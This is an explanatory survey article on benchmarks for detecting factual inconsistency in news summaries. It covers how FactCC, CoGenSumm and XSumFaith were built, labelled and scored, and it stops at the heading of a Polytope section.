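# Benchmarks for Detecting Factual Inconsistency in Summaries: FactCC, XSumFaith, Polytope, SummEval and FRANK

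## What a summary inconsistency benchmark contains

A summary inconsistency benchmark is a collection of documents, machine-written summaries of them, and human judgements of whether each summary keeps to its document. Researchers use these collections to test metrics, also called detectors, which are automatic methods for finding summaries that misreport their source. FactCC, XSumFaith, Polytope, SummEval and FRANK all appeared between 2019 and 2021 and use news articles. They were needed because neural summarizers wrote fluent text but still got facts wrong, and the usual quality measures, which counted the words a summary shared with a human-written one, could miss these errors. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but hardly changes the count. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two sentences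 about a holiday in Hawaii that contradict each other but share nearly all their words.

### Consistency and truth

Take a short invented article:

> A water pipe burst beneath a museum in Oslo on Tuesday and flooded two storerooms. Staff carried 40 paintings to an upper floor. The director, Ingrid Dahl, said the water had damaged none of them. The museum will reopen on Friday.

Three programs summarize it:

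- A burst pipe flooded two storerooms at an Oslo museum, which will reopen on Friday.
- A burst pipe damaged 40 paintings at a museum in Oslo.
- A burst pipe flooded two storerooms at a museum in Oslo, the capital of Norway.

The summary that mentions Friday is consistent because the article supports every statement in it. "Damaged 40 paintings" combines a number, noun and verb from the article into a claim that the director denies. This is an intrinsic error, a statement that misrepresents information found in the source. Oslo is the capital of Norway, but the article never mentions it. A statement that adds information not found in the source is an extrinsic error, even if it is true.

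Now suppose the reporter got the day wrong and the museum reopens on Saturday. The Friday summary is then false but still consistent with its source. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction between consistency checking and fact checking in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. Fact checking tests a claim against all available knowledge, while a consistency check compares it only with the source document, which may itself be wrong.

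Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" slightly differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) mark any words that the document does not support, except paraphrases and whatever a reader can infer. One summary they discuss calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", but the article names him as a candidate and does not confirm that he ever held the office. They class the error as intrinsic because the summary misuses material from the article. Huang and colleagues reserve "intrinsic" for statements that the source contradicts, so they would probably class the same phrase as extrinsic. The summary is inconsistent under both definitions, so the difference matters only when counting the two types separately.

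A bigger disagreement is whether a true addition is an error at all. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus in the field and favoured accepting additions that are true and improve the summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, support this view with an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker". The summarizer wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and helps the reader. But Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, count such a summary as inconsistent, calling it "accurate but inconsistent", partly because, they argue, most of the unsupported additions summarizers make are wrong.

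Counting unsupported content as an error was more justified for some summarizers than for others. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 percent of extrinsic errors were false as well as unsupported. Cao and colleagues checked 862 names, dates, numbers and similar items that BART, a stronger summarizer, had added to its summaries. They found 441 to be true, even though they counted an item as false whenever a web search could not settle it. Treating all these additions as errors would therefore count about half of them as wrong when they were correct. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because one judged whole summaries and the other single items.

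### From article to label

A benchmark's makers first run several summarizers on the same set of articles. Reading a whole article takes time, as Laban and colleagues note, and an annotator who has read it once can judge several summaries of it. The benchmark can contain only the mistakes that the chosen summarizers make.

A benchmark also needs annotators to label its summaries. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators and ran two pilot rounds with them. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowd workers, judged the results too unreliable, and labelled the summaries themselves.

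Annotators can mark the exact words at fault, judge each sentence, or judge the whole summary. This choice affects the class balance, the shares of consistent and inconsistent items in the dataset. If one sentence in ten contains an error and errors occur independently, 90 percent of sentences are consistent, but only about 66 percent of four-sentence summaries are (0.9 to the fourth power).

A benchmark then needs a rule for combining several annotators' marks into one label. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated when all three annotators had marked the same word as the same type of error. Accepting any single annotator's mark would have counted more summaries as hallucinated. In the SummaC benchmark, which converts six datasets to one yes-or-no test, Laban and colleagues called a FRANK summary consistent when most of its annotators had found no error, but a SummEval summary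 only when all three annotators had given it the top score.

### CNN/DM and XSum

The articles in all five datasets come from two collections. One is CNN/DM, short for CNN/DailyMail, which started as a reading test. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský et al., 2015) gathered about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles with the bullet points their newsrooms had attached, and blanked out names in the bullets for a program to fill in. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) put the bullets back in order and treated them as a multi-sentence summary.

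*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each article begins with an introductory sentence, typically written by its author. XSum uses that sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the document. About 83 percent of the two-word sequences in the summaries do not appear in the documents, compared with about 54 percent for the CNN and Daily Mail bullet-point summaries.

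Hermann and colleagues stressed that the bullets do not simply copy sentences, and the bullets indeed seldom do, but programs trained on them copy more often. The summarizer in *Get To The Point* (2017), a pointer-generator, copied whole article sentences 35 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent for the human-written summaries. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found that about 7 percent of the three-word sequences in a pointer-generator's summaries did not appear in the article when it was trained on CNN/DM, compared with 91 percent when it was trained on XSum.

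The pointer-generator makes the effect of rewording unusually easy to see, because it has an explicit switch. It computes the probability of each next word *w* as

P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · P_copy(w)

where P_vocab draws on the model's general vocabulary, P_copy draws on the words of the article, and p_gen sets the mix. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, measured an average p_gen of 0.20 on CNN/DM and 0.83 on XSum. They then took the CNN/DM model and forced the switch upward. For an article about a 20-year-old footballer with six goals that season, the unaltered model copied the six goals correctly. With copying switched off entirely, it produced a 19-year-old with three.

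Human judgements follow the same pattern. Durmus and colleagues excluded sentences that were nonsensical or copied from the article, then asked crowd workers whether the rest were faithful to it. For the pointer-generator, the average share of "faithful" votes was 70 percent on CNN/DM and 40 percent on XSum. For BERTSUM, a stronger summarizer, it was 95 and 61 percent. Statements that conflict with the article were more common on CNN/DM, and added information was more common on XSum.

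Part of the gap comes from how Narayan and colleagues built XSum. News writers tend to put full names, titles and places in the opening sentence and refer back to them afterwards. XSum uses that sentence as the summary and removes it from the document, so some of those facts appear only in the summary. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported words in 77 percent of the journalists' own XSum summaries, and a program trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported details too.

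Models trained on more heavily reworded summaries can also be less faithful. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) used headlines and how-to guides rather than either collection. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source, and trained one model on each group. On the headlines, annotators judged 72 percent of the output faithful for the model trained on the most reworded summaries and 89 percent for the model trained on the most copied ones. On the how-to guides, the figures were 68 and 91 percent. A detector that only measured copying would therefore detect some real differences in faithfulness, which is a reason for caution when one test mixes both collections.

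### How metrics reach a verdict

Entailment models come from a neighbouring task, natural language inference, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Laban and colleagues pair every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary and let the model estimate the probability E that the first entails the second. In the simpler of their two metrics, each summary sentence keeps the score of its best supporting sentence, and the average of these is the score of the summary:

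score = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ

Here i runs over document sentences and j over the N summary sentences.

Question-based metrics generate questions from the summary and check the answers against the document. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a summary in which the Knicks beat the Bucks and an article in which they beat the Rockets. One model selects "the Bucks" from the summary and generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", a second model answers "the Rockets" from the article, and the mismatch lowers the score.

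Other metrics are classifiers trained on artificial errors, so researchers don't have to label thousands of real ones. Kryściński and colleagues took sentences from news articles and used rules to swap names, numbers or pronouns, or to add or remove negations. Their classifier, also called FactCC, learned to tell the altered sentences from intact and paraphrased ones. It is weak on errors that the rules do not imitate.

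Parse-based checks test the grammatical links between words. Goyal and Durrett (2020) break a sentence into links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its object, and use a trained model to estimate whether the source supports each link (*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*). In the museum example, the link from "damaged" to "paintings" should fail, while the link between "burst" and "pipe" should pass. Strictly, one failed link makes the sentence inconsistent, but scoring by the worst link proved unstable, so they average over all links.

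The most recent approach is to prompt a general language model as a judge. *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (2024) describes a prompt that contains a news article, a one-sentence claim and one solved example, and the model replies in a single word. The model may well have learned relevant facts in training, such as that Oslo is the capital of Norway, so the prompt needs to make clear that the claim should be judged only against the article.

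A one-word judge gives a label directly, but most other metrics give a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a summary counts as consistent. Laban and colleagues work through a summary whose three sentences have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for an average of 0.67. The summary passes at a threshold of 0.5, even though its third sentence is unsupported, but fails at 0.8. Raising the threshold catches more inconsistent summaries but also rejects more consistent ones. Researchers usually choose the threshold on one part of a dataset, the validation set, and measure performance on another, often by balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent summaries equal weight.

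### Agreement between annotators

All of this treats the human label as the right answer, and people disagree. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because two annotators who call almost everything consistent will agree most of the time without reading a word. Kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two annotators agree on 91 percent of summaries and each labels half of them consistent, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.82. If each instead labels 90 percent consistent, chance agreement rises to 82 percent (0.9² + 0.1²), and the same 91 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.5.

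Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators. Cao and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81, which they describe as almost perfect, with two co-authors and three graduate students as annotators. Crowd workers have found the task harder. Kryściński and colleagues cite earlier work in which kappa reached 0.75 only with 12 annotations per example. Kappa can't be computed when only one person labelled each summary.

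Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. If one team told its annotators to accept true background knowledge and another told its annotators to reject it, both might report excellent agreement but give opposite labels to the summary that mentions Norway.

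## CoGenSumm and FactCC: single sentences marked right or wrong

For both CoGenSumm and FactCC, a person reads one summary sentence and marks it right or wrong. Both appeared in 2019 and use CNN/DM. CoGenSumm came first, in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, where Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) set out to learn whether entailment models could pick out summaries with errors. Laban and colleagues call the dataset CoGenSumm, short for "Correctness of Generated Summaries", in their SummaC benchmark, where each labelled summary became a separate yes-or-no item.

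### Ranking a correct sentence above an incorrect one

A summarizer usually generates several candidate summaries before outputting one, so an entailment model could in principle choose the best-supported candidate. Falke and colleagues sampled five candidates from one summarizer for each of 200 articles and had crowd workers label them. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, and the summarizer's own first choice was incorrect in 42.1 percent of these cases. Reordering the candidates with BERT, then a new language model, cut this to 28.0 percent. ESIM, an older entailment model, cut it only to 39.3 percent, and two other models increased it. When the team used ESIM on 100 new articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 percent. ESIM clearly did not help there, though a difference of three summaries is too small to prove that it did harm.

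They then built a simpler test with 373 items. Each item has one sentence from an article and two summary sentences about the same content, one correct and one incorrect. A model succeeds if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability of following from the source, and a tie counts as a failure. Guessing gets half the items wrong. ESIM got 32.4 percent wrong, BERT 35.9 percent, and the weakest of the five models 42.6 percent. Crowd workers got 16.1 percent wrong.

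One source sentence reports that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser has opened for inspection, a day after his death. The incorrect summary describes the home as "built for inspection". All five models gave this summary at least a 96 percent chance of following from the source, probably because nearly all its words come from the source. Only BERT scored the correct sentence higher, at 99 percent. BERT therefore passes the ranking test, but a detector judging sentences one at a time would need a threshold between 96 and 99 percent to tell the two apart.

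Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, found a similar gap in an early version of ChatGPT. An article said that people on welfare payments provided half of a rental company's income, and the summary sentence left out "half of". ChatGPT called the sentence consistent when it judged that sentence alone. When it was also given a correct sentence, it chose the correct one and pointed out the missing proportion. Ranking is easier because the second sentence draws attention to the difference, and because there is no threshold to choose.

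Other researchers reused the 373 items to test metrics. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) tested QAGS, a question-based metric. Goyal and Durrett tested their parse-based metric and a simple rule that counts how many of a summary's grammatical links also occur in the source sentence.

| Method | Items ranked correctly (%) | Reported by |
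|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on entailment data | 64.1 | Falke and colleagues |
| ESIM | 67.6 | Falke and colleagues |
| BERT, retrained | 67.9 | Kryściński and colleagues |
| FactCC classifier | 70.0 | Kryściński and colleagues |
| QAGS | 72.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| BERT, retrained again | 72.3 | Goyal and Durrett |
| Counting shared grammatical links | 74.8 | Goyal and Durrett |
| ELECTRA, trained on entailment data | 82.0 | Goyal and Durrett |
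| Parse-based metric | 83.6 | Goyal and Durrett |
| Crowd workers | 83.9 | Falke and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 version | 85.2 | Luo and colleagues |

ELECTRA, a newer language model, soon overturned the original verdict on entailment models by scoring close to the crowd workers after training on the same kind of entailment data. Three teams trained BERT on the same entailment collection, and their scores varied by eight points, so a gap of two or three points between metrics means little here. Goyal and Durrett saw the same instability within a single training run, where their ELECTRA model got steadily better at entailment while its ranking score fluctuated.

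The link-counting rule beat QAGS and every version of BERT without any training to judge consistency. All the incorrect sentences come from one summarizer, which often joined a subject from one part of a sentence to an object from another. Comparing grammatical links catches that mistake well. ChatGPT's lead over the crowd workers is about five items, and some of the "human errors" may be wrong labels, since crowd workers also supplied the labels.

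### How many crowd workers a reliable label needs

Falke and colleagues showed workers the article beside the summary and had them mark each summary sentence correct, incorrect or unclear. They avoided the word "entailment" and asked whether the sentence was "correct given the information in the article". To save time, they highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. A summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences did. Most sentences were correct and the errors could be subtle, so workers had to read carefully.

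To find out how many crowd workers should label each sentence, two lab members labelled 140 sentences from 50 summaries and agreed on a reference answer for each. The team then collected 14 crowd labels per sentence and merged them with a statistical model that gives reliable workers more weight. Merged labels from three workers already agreed substantially with the reference, and agreement stopped improving at nine workers, with a kappa of 0.74.

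Later papers report this finding differently. Kryściński and colleagues take their figure of 12 annotations per example from it, while Laban and colleagues say that high agreement took as many as eight annotators. Neither group mentions that three annotators did fairly well.

Falke and colleagues used nine workers to compare three summarizers on 100 articles. The pointer-generator, which copies heavily, got 8 percent of its summaries wrong, compared with 25 and 26 percent for two newer systems that reworded more.

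Kryściński and colleagues had less success with crowd workers and did not use their labels for FactCC. In a separate experiment, they gave 100 of their test items to three workers each and measured a kappa of only 0.16. Highlighting the passages that a model considered relevant raised it to 0.25 and made the work about a fifth faster. Both figures are much lower than the 0.74 from Falke and colleagues, but they measure agreement between individual workers. Falke and colleagues compared a merged label with an expert one, and merging cancels out many individual mistakes.

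Stricter screening may also help. Wang and colleagues accepted only workers with a long record of approved tasks, required a short explanation for every judgement, and planted copied and scrambled sentences to catch careless workers. With three workers per summary, agreement was 0.51 on CNN/DM and 0.34 on XSum, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The summaries also differed, so the screening can't explain all of the improvement. Still, crowd labels were more usable than the FactCC experience alone would suggest.

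### The FactCC test set

"FactCC" can mean a hand-labelled test set, an artificial training set or a trained classifier. In a list of benchmarks, it means the hand-labelled set.

Kryściński and colleagues gathered summaries from ten CNN/DM summarizers, including the three that Falke and colleagues had studied. They split the summaries into sentences and labelled each one themselves as consistent or inconsistent with the whole article. This gave 931 article-sentence pairs for development and 503 for testing. In one test pair, the article quotes Angela Moore, a publicist, as saying that the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren. In the summary sentence, Moore is the one at home with "his grandchildren".

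Single sentences are easier for a metric to check because an error can't be averaged out by several good sentences. But the evidence may be spread over a long article, so a metric that compares sentences only in pairs can miss it. Some errors also depend on how the sentences of a summary relate, such as a "he" that refers to the wrong person or events told in the wrong order. A test of isolated sentences does little to measure whether a metric catches these errors.

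The labellers skipped sentences that were too badly generated to read, so they did not have to decide whether nonsense is inconsistent, and metrics are not tested on it. A metric that handles garbled text badly could therefore do well on FactCC and poorly on the output of a real summarizer. Wang and colleagues instead told their workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent.

The labels don't record what kind of error a sentence contains, so someone has to read the sentences to find out which kinds a metric misses. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) read part of the data and found errors in only 14 percent of the development summaries. Most were intrinsic and came from compressing one sentence or fusing two. For example, one summary describes two boys from Delaware as being in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands",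 but they were in hospital after a trip there. Added facts were rare, so FactCC hardly tests whether a metric can spot them.

The small number of inconsistent sentences also makes scores noisy. If about 15 percent of the 503 test sentences are inconsistent, there are roughly 75 of them, and missing one more lowers balanced accuracy by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

### The artificial training set

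Kryściński and colleagues made their artificial examples from random sentences in CNN/DM articles. They used the original sentences and their paraphrases as consistent examples, and altered versions of both as inconsistent ones. This produced 1,003,355 examples, split almost evenly between the two labels.

| Change | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Translate the sentence into another language and back | Consistent |
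| Entity swap | "coach Guy Luzon" becomes "coach Bordeaux" | Inconsistent |
| Number swap | "$12.6million lien" becomes "$3.45million lien" | Inconsistent |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" | Inconsistent |
| Negation | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow wasn't predicted" | Inconsistent |
| Noise | "Snow was predicted" becomes "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

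The rules replace a name or number with another from the same article. They treat people, places and institutions as a single group, so one swap replaced a football coach's name with "Bordeaux". Noise repeats or deletes words at random, so that a classifier learns to handle clumsy text.

These examples are easy to produce, but they look different from real summaries. Each starts as a single article sentence, so none of them combines facts from distant parts of the article. The swaps reuse names and numbers from the article, so the data has almost no invented details. Goyal and Durrett compared the artificial errors with real ones and found a clear mismatch. Where the artificial set did contain mistakes about events, nearly all came from pronoun swaps.

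### The trained classifier

The FactCC classifier is a version of BERT that takes the article and one summary sentence as input and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. It was trained on the artificial examples, and the hand-labelled development set was used to choose the best saved version. A variant, FactCCX, also marks the suspect words and the passage of the article that should support them.

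In the 2019 preprint, Kryściński and colleagues reported these results on the 503 test pairs:

| Model | Weighted accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on entailment data | 51.51 | 0.09 |
| BERT trained on fact-checking data | 52.07 | 0.09 |
| FactCC | 74.15 | 0.51 |
| FactCCX | 72.88 | 0.50 |

Weighted accuracy here is balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent with the share of inconsistent sentences that the model flags. Assuming the F1 is for the inconsistent class, FactCC caught roughly 60 percent of the inconsistent sentences and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the consistent ones. The entailment baseline caught about 5 percent of the inconsistent sentences.

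The published 2020 version has slightly different accuracies, 72.65 for FactCC and 51.39 for the entailment baseline, possibly because of corrections to some mismatched test examples noted in the project's code repository. F1 changed far more, to 0.86 for both models. That would fit a switch to F1 over all sentences, which a model can raise by labeling nearly everything consistent. Either way, the F1 figures from the two versions should not be compared.

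The baseline was also weaker than it needed to be. Before training it, Kryściński and colleagues removed the "neutral" examples, in which one text neither supports nor contradicts the other, so the model never trained on claims that are merely unsupported. The model was also given whole articles, although entailment data consists mostly of single sentences. Laban and colleagues showed how much this matters with the three-sentence summary whose last sentence scored 0.04. The summary scored 0.91 when an entailment model processed it and the document whole. The low baseline score is therefore poor evidence against entailment models in general.

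FactCC's own score also needs qualification. In Goyal and Durrett's tests, classifiers trained on artificial data scored above 90 percent on unseen artificial examples, but only about 75 percent on the FactCC test set. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) cite later evidence that the FactCC classifier does well only on easier cases, where copied summaries tend to be right and reworded ones wrong. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of the classifier's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but simple rules can't produce.

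On XSum, which was harder still, the published FactCC classifier scored 54.11, below the entailment baseline's 59.92. Goyal and Durrett found that 60 percent of the errors a strong summarizer made on XSum were extrinsic. A classifier trained on examples made by swapping names within an article does not learn to find errors of this kind.

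## XSumFaith: unsupported words marked in one-sentence summaries

XSumFaith has many added facts, whereas FactCC has very few. Maynez and colleagues built it in 2020 to measure how often summarizers trained on XSum write things the article does not support. They call this unsupported content "hallucination" and describe a summary that has none as "faithful", which here means the same as consistent. The name XSumFaith comes from the SummaC benchmark. *TRUE* (2022), another collection of consistency datasets, lists the same data as MNBM, after the creators' initials.

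### Marking the words

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 random articles from XSum's test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, 2,500 in all. One was the journalist's own. The others came from four programs:

- the pointer-generator
- TConvS2S, the network that Narayan and colleagues introduced along with XSum
- TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) trained only on XSum
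- BertS2S, a similar Transformer that started from BERT and so had already learned from a large amount of other text

Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because single sentences are quick to annotate. They also argued that if summarizers hallucinate on such short summaries, they must do so on longer ones. That may be true, but the error rate on XSum is not a good estimate of the rate on datasets with longer summaries. The pointer-generator got about 75 percent of its summaries wrong on XSum, but only 8 percent when Falke and colleagues tested it on CNN/DM.

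Three trained annotators read each article and summary, marked every unsupported stretch of words, and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. They had strict instructions to ignore writing quality. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three marked the same word as the same type of error, so a summary with a wrong date can still count as faithful if one annotator missed it.

The share of summaries counted as consistent depends heavily on the rule for combining annotators' marks. For a follow-up study, Maynez and colleagues selected the machine-written summaries with at least one marked hallucination, which came to 1,869 of 2,000, or 93 percent. Their published percentages imply only about 1,530, or 77 percent. The follow-up probably included every summary that even one annotator had marked. If so, 7 percent of the machine-written summaries are consistent under that rule, compared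 with 23 percent under the rule behind the published percentages. *TRUE* uses a majority vote, which falls between the two.

Annotators agreed well on which words to mark, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the system. But the marks are often too long to show where the error is. In a sample entry in the *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, one mark covers a whole sentence about the golfer Rory McIlroy. Cao and colleagues found that annotators often marked the entire summary when it missed the point of the article, including any correct names. The marks are therefore better for a yes-or-no label than for testing whether a detector can locate an error.

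### The London mayoral election

One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the vote to be the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. Maynez and colleagues show one-sentence summaries of it by five programs, including a version of GPT that they later dropped because of its poor automatic scores.

| System | What its summary claims | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" is the new mayor | First name, party and result |
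| TConvS2S | Goldsmith, a "former London mayoral candidate", will stand | The earlier candidacy |
| TranS2S | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is the candidate | Khan's past office and his selection |
| GPT | "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP, wants to be Labour's candidate in 2016 | Surname, party and year |
| BertS2S | Goldsmith will contest the election | None |

The pointer-generator's sentence announced the wrong winner of an election that had not yet happened, yet it scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of the words a summary shares with the human-written one. BertS2S, the best system, averaged 38.4 across the 500 articles.

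The year "2016" is an extrinsic addition, because the article says only that the current mayor will step down "next year". But the year is correct, and the journalist's own summary also includes it.

### Results by system

| Source of the summary | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) | Faithful (%) | Hallucinated but true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 2.6 |
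| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 5.4 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | Not checked |

BertS2S has the most faithful summaries, but only about 11 more out of 500 than the pointer-generator. The two systems differ more in the amount of unsupported text. Counting all three annotators' marks, the pointer-generator had 12,075 extrinsic words and BertS2S had 9,302.

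The journalists rank below two of the four programs because they wrote their sentences as introductions, which XSum removed from the articles. Even their intrinsic errors can be harmless. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, so a journalist who writes "President Obama" makes an intrinsic error.

The programs made intrinsic errors more than twice as often as the journalists, a statistically significant difference. Unlike added facts, these extra errors are hard to attribute to the training data, and they suggest that the programs misread the articles.

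Laban and colleagues kept all 2,500 summaries when they converted the dataset, so one in five benchmark items is a sentence written by a journalist. A detector gets credit for flagging one of these sentences even when everything in it is true.

### Checking the additions against outside sources

In the follow-up study, three annotators judged whether each of the 1,869 summaries was true. They could use the article, Wikipedia and Google. A summary counted as false if it contradicted its article, and as true only if there was evidence for everything it stated. Maynez and colleagues left out the journalists' summaries, which they presumed to be true.

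The XSumFaith paper reports that over 90 percent of BertS2S's hallucinations were false, but its table gives 89 percent. In that table, 73.1 percent of BertS2S's summaries were hallucinated, and 7.8 percent of all its summaries were hallucinated but true. For the four programs together, 93 percent of hallucinated summaries were false.

These figures are for whole summaries, and a single wrong detail makes a summary false. The GPT sentence about the mayoral election has the right year but is false because no Conservative MP was called Zac Goldwin. A summary also counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. So the share of individual additions that were false could be well below 90 percent.

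### Is a true addition an error?

Maynez and colleagues accept useful true additions, such as "2016", because people naturally use what they know when they summarize. A good sports report, for example, shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should suit what that audience knows.

The stricter rule is still in use. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of language-model hallucinations, counts unsupported statements in summaries as hallucinated "even if factually correct". *AgenticSum* (2026), which describes a system for summarizing clinical notes, applies the same rule and does not let its checking model rely on medical knowledge or plausible inference. The rule makes sense for clinical notes because a doctor needs to know whether a particular patient takes a drug, even if most patients with the same condition take it.

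The strict rule also takes less work, because annotators need only the document. However, XSumFaith provides no evidence that it produces more reliable labels. Annotators agreed much more when judging whether a summary was true (kappa of 0.88 to 0.91) than when marking unsupported words (0.67 to 0.73). The tasks differ, since one asks for a single verdict and the other for a label on every word, but judging truth was clearly not too subjective to be workable.

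The strict rule can also make human writers look worse than they are. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent language models on five datasets, using automatic methods that check each claim separately. One dataset, SciNews, pairs research papers with summaries for the general public. When only the paper counted as evidence, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models 0.724 to 0.752. When web pages also counted, the human summaries scored higher than the models. On the other four datasets, where the writers were not expected to explain things to outsiders, the human summaries led even under the strict rule, by about 0.06.

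A third option is to give true additions their own label. For *CLIFF* (2021), annotators marked world knowledge separately and counted an addition as an extrinsic error only if they could not confirm it on Wikipedia. Even with true additions allowed, 58.7 percent of the summaries by BART and 44.0 percent of those by PEGASUS, a newer system, had at least one extrinsic error.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, define such a label formally. If D is the document, E is outside knowledge and s is a sentence of the summary, then s is "Out-Dependent" when

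D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s

The sentence follows from the document combined with outside knowledge, but not from the document alone. For example, one article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and its summary gives the year as 2014. The year is correct, but a reader has to look it up, as with "2016" in the London example. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page.

Of 2,044 sentences written by language models, about 8 percent were Out-Dependent and 14 percent were unfaithful. More than a third of the unsupported or contradictory sentences were therefore true, compared with about a tenth of BertS2S's hallucinated summaries. The comparison is rough because one figure counts sentences and the other counts whole summaries, and the documents also differ. But it suggests that as summarizers have improved, a larger share of what the strict rule flags as an error is correct.

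### Which automatic scores matched the labels

Maynez and colleagues also tested how well several automatic scores matched their annotators' judgements. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
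| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Like ROUGE, BERTScore compares a summary with the human-written one, but it compares meaning instead of exact words. On XSum, the human-written summary is usually unfaithful itself, so a summary's similarity to it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The entailment model did best, although a similar model had barely beaten guessing on FactCC. One likely reason is that Maynez and colleagues kept the "neutral" training examples that Kryściński and colleagues had removed, and most XSumFaith errors are of this kind. Their model still accepted too many summaries, classifying 38 percent of the pointer-generator's summaries as following from the article, while the annotators accepted 25 percent.

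The question-answering score was almost useless. In one summary, a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from it asks what type of mine collapsed, and the article gives the same answer, "coal", so the summary passes even though it makes no sense. The programs' summaries yielded only about 1.4 questions each, so one lucky match could decide the score. This problem comes from applying the method to single sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how question-based metrics perform on longer summaries.

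Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment model to choose the best of the four programs' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5 percent, from 26.9 percent for BertS2S alone, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that entailment is easy to game, since a summary that just copies the article's first sentence will always pass.

### Errors in the labels

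*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels from *TRUE* for 160 of the summaries. Four language models relabelled the summaries, and their combined label differed from the original in 39.4 percent of cases. Two of the researchers then reviewed those cases without seeing either label. They concluded that about 27 of the 160 original labels (16.9 percent) were wrong. Nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with, so there may be more errors.

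Only 10.6 percent of the summaries in this version are labelled consistent, which would be about 17 in a sample of 160. At least ten of the 27 wrong labels must therefore mark consistent summaries as inconsistent. With so few consistent summaries, such errors can seriously distort a detector's score. FRANK's annotators later labelled some of the same summaries under different rules, which gives another way to check the labels.

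*Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, includes 1,250 XSumFaith summaries as a yes-or-no test scored by plain accuracy. In the SummaC version it uses, only about 10 percent of the summaries count as consistent, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 90 percent.

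## Polytope: eight error types, not all of them factual

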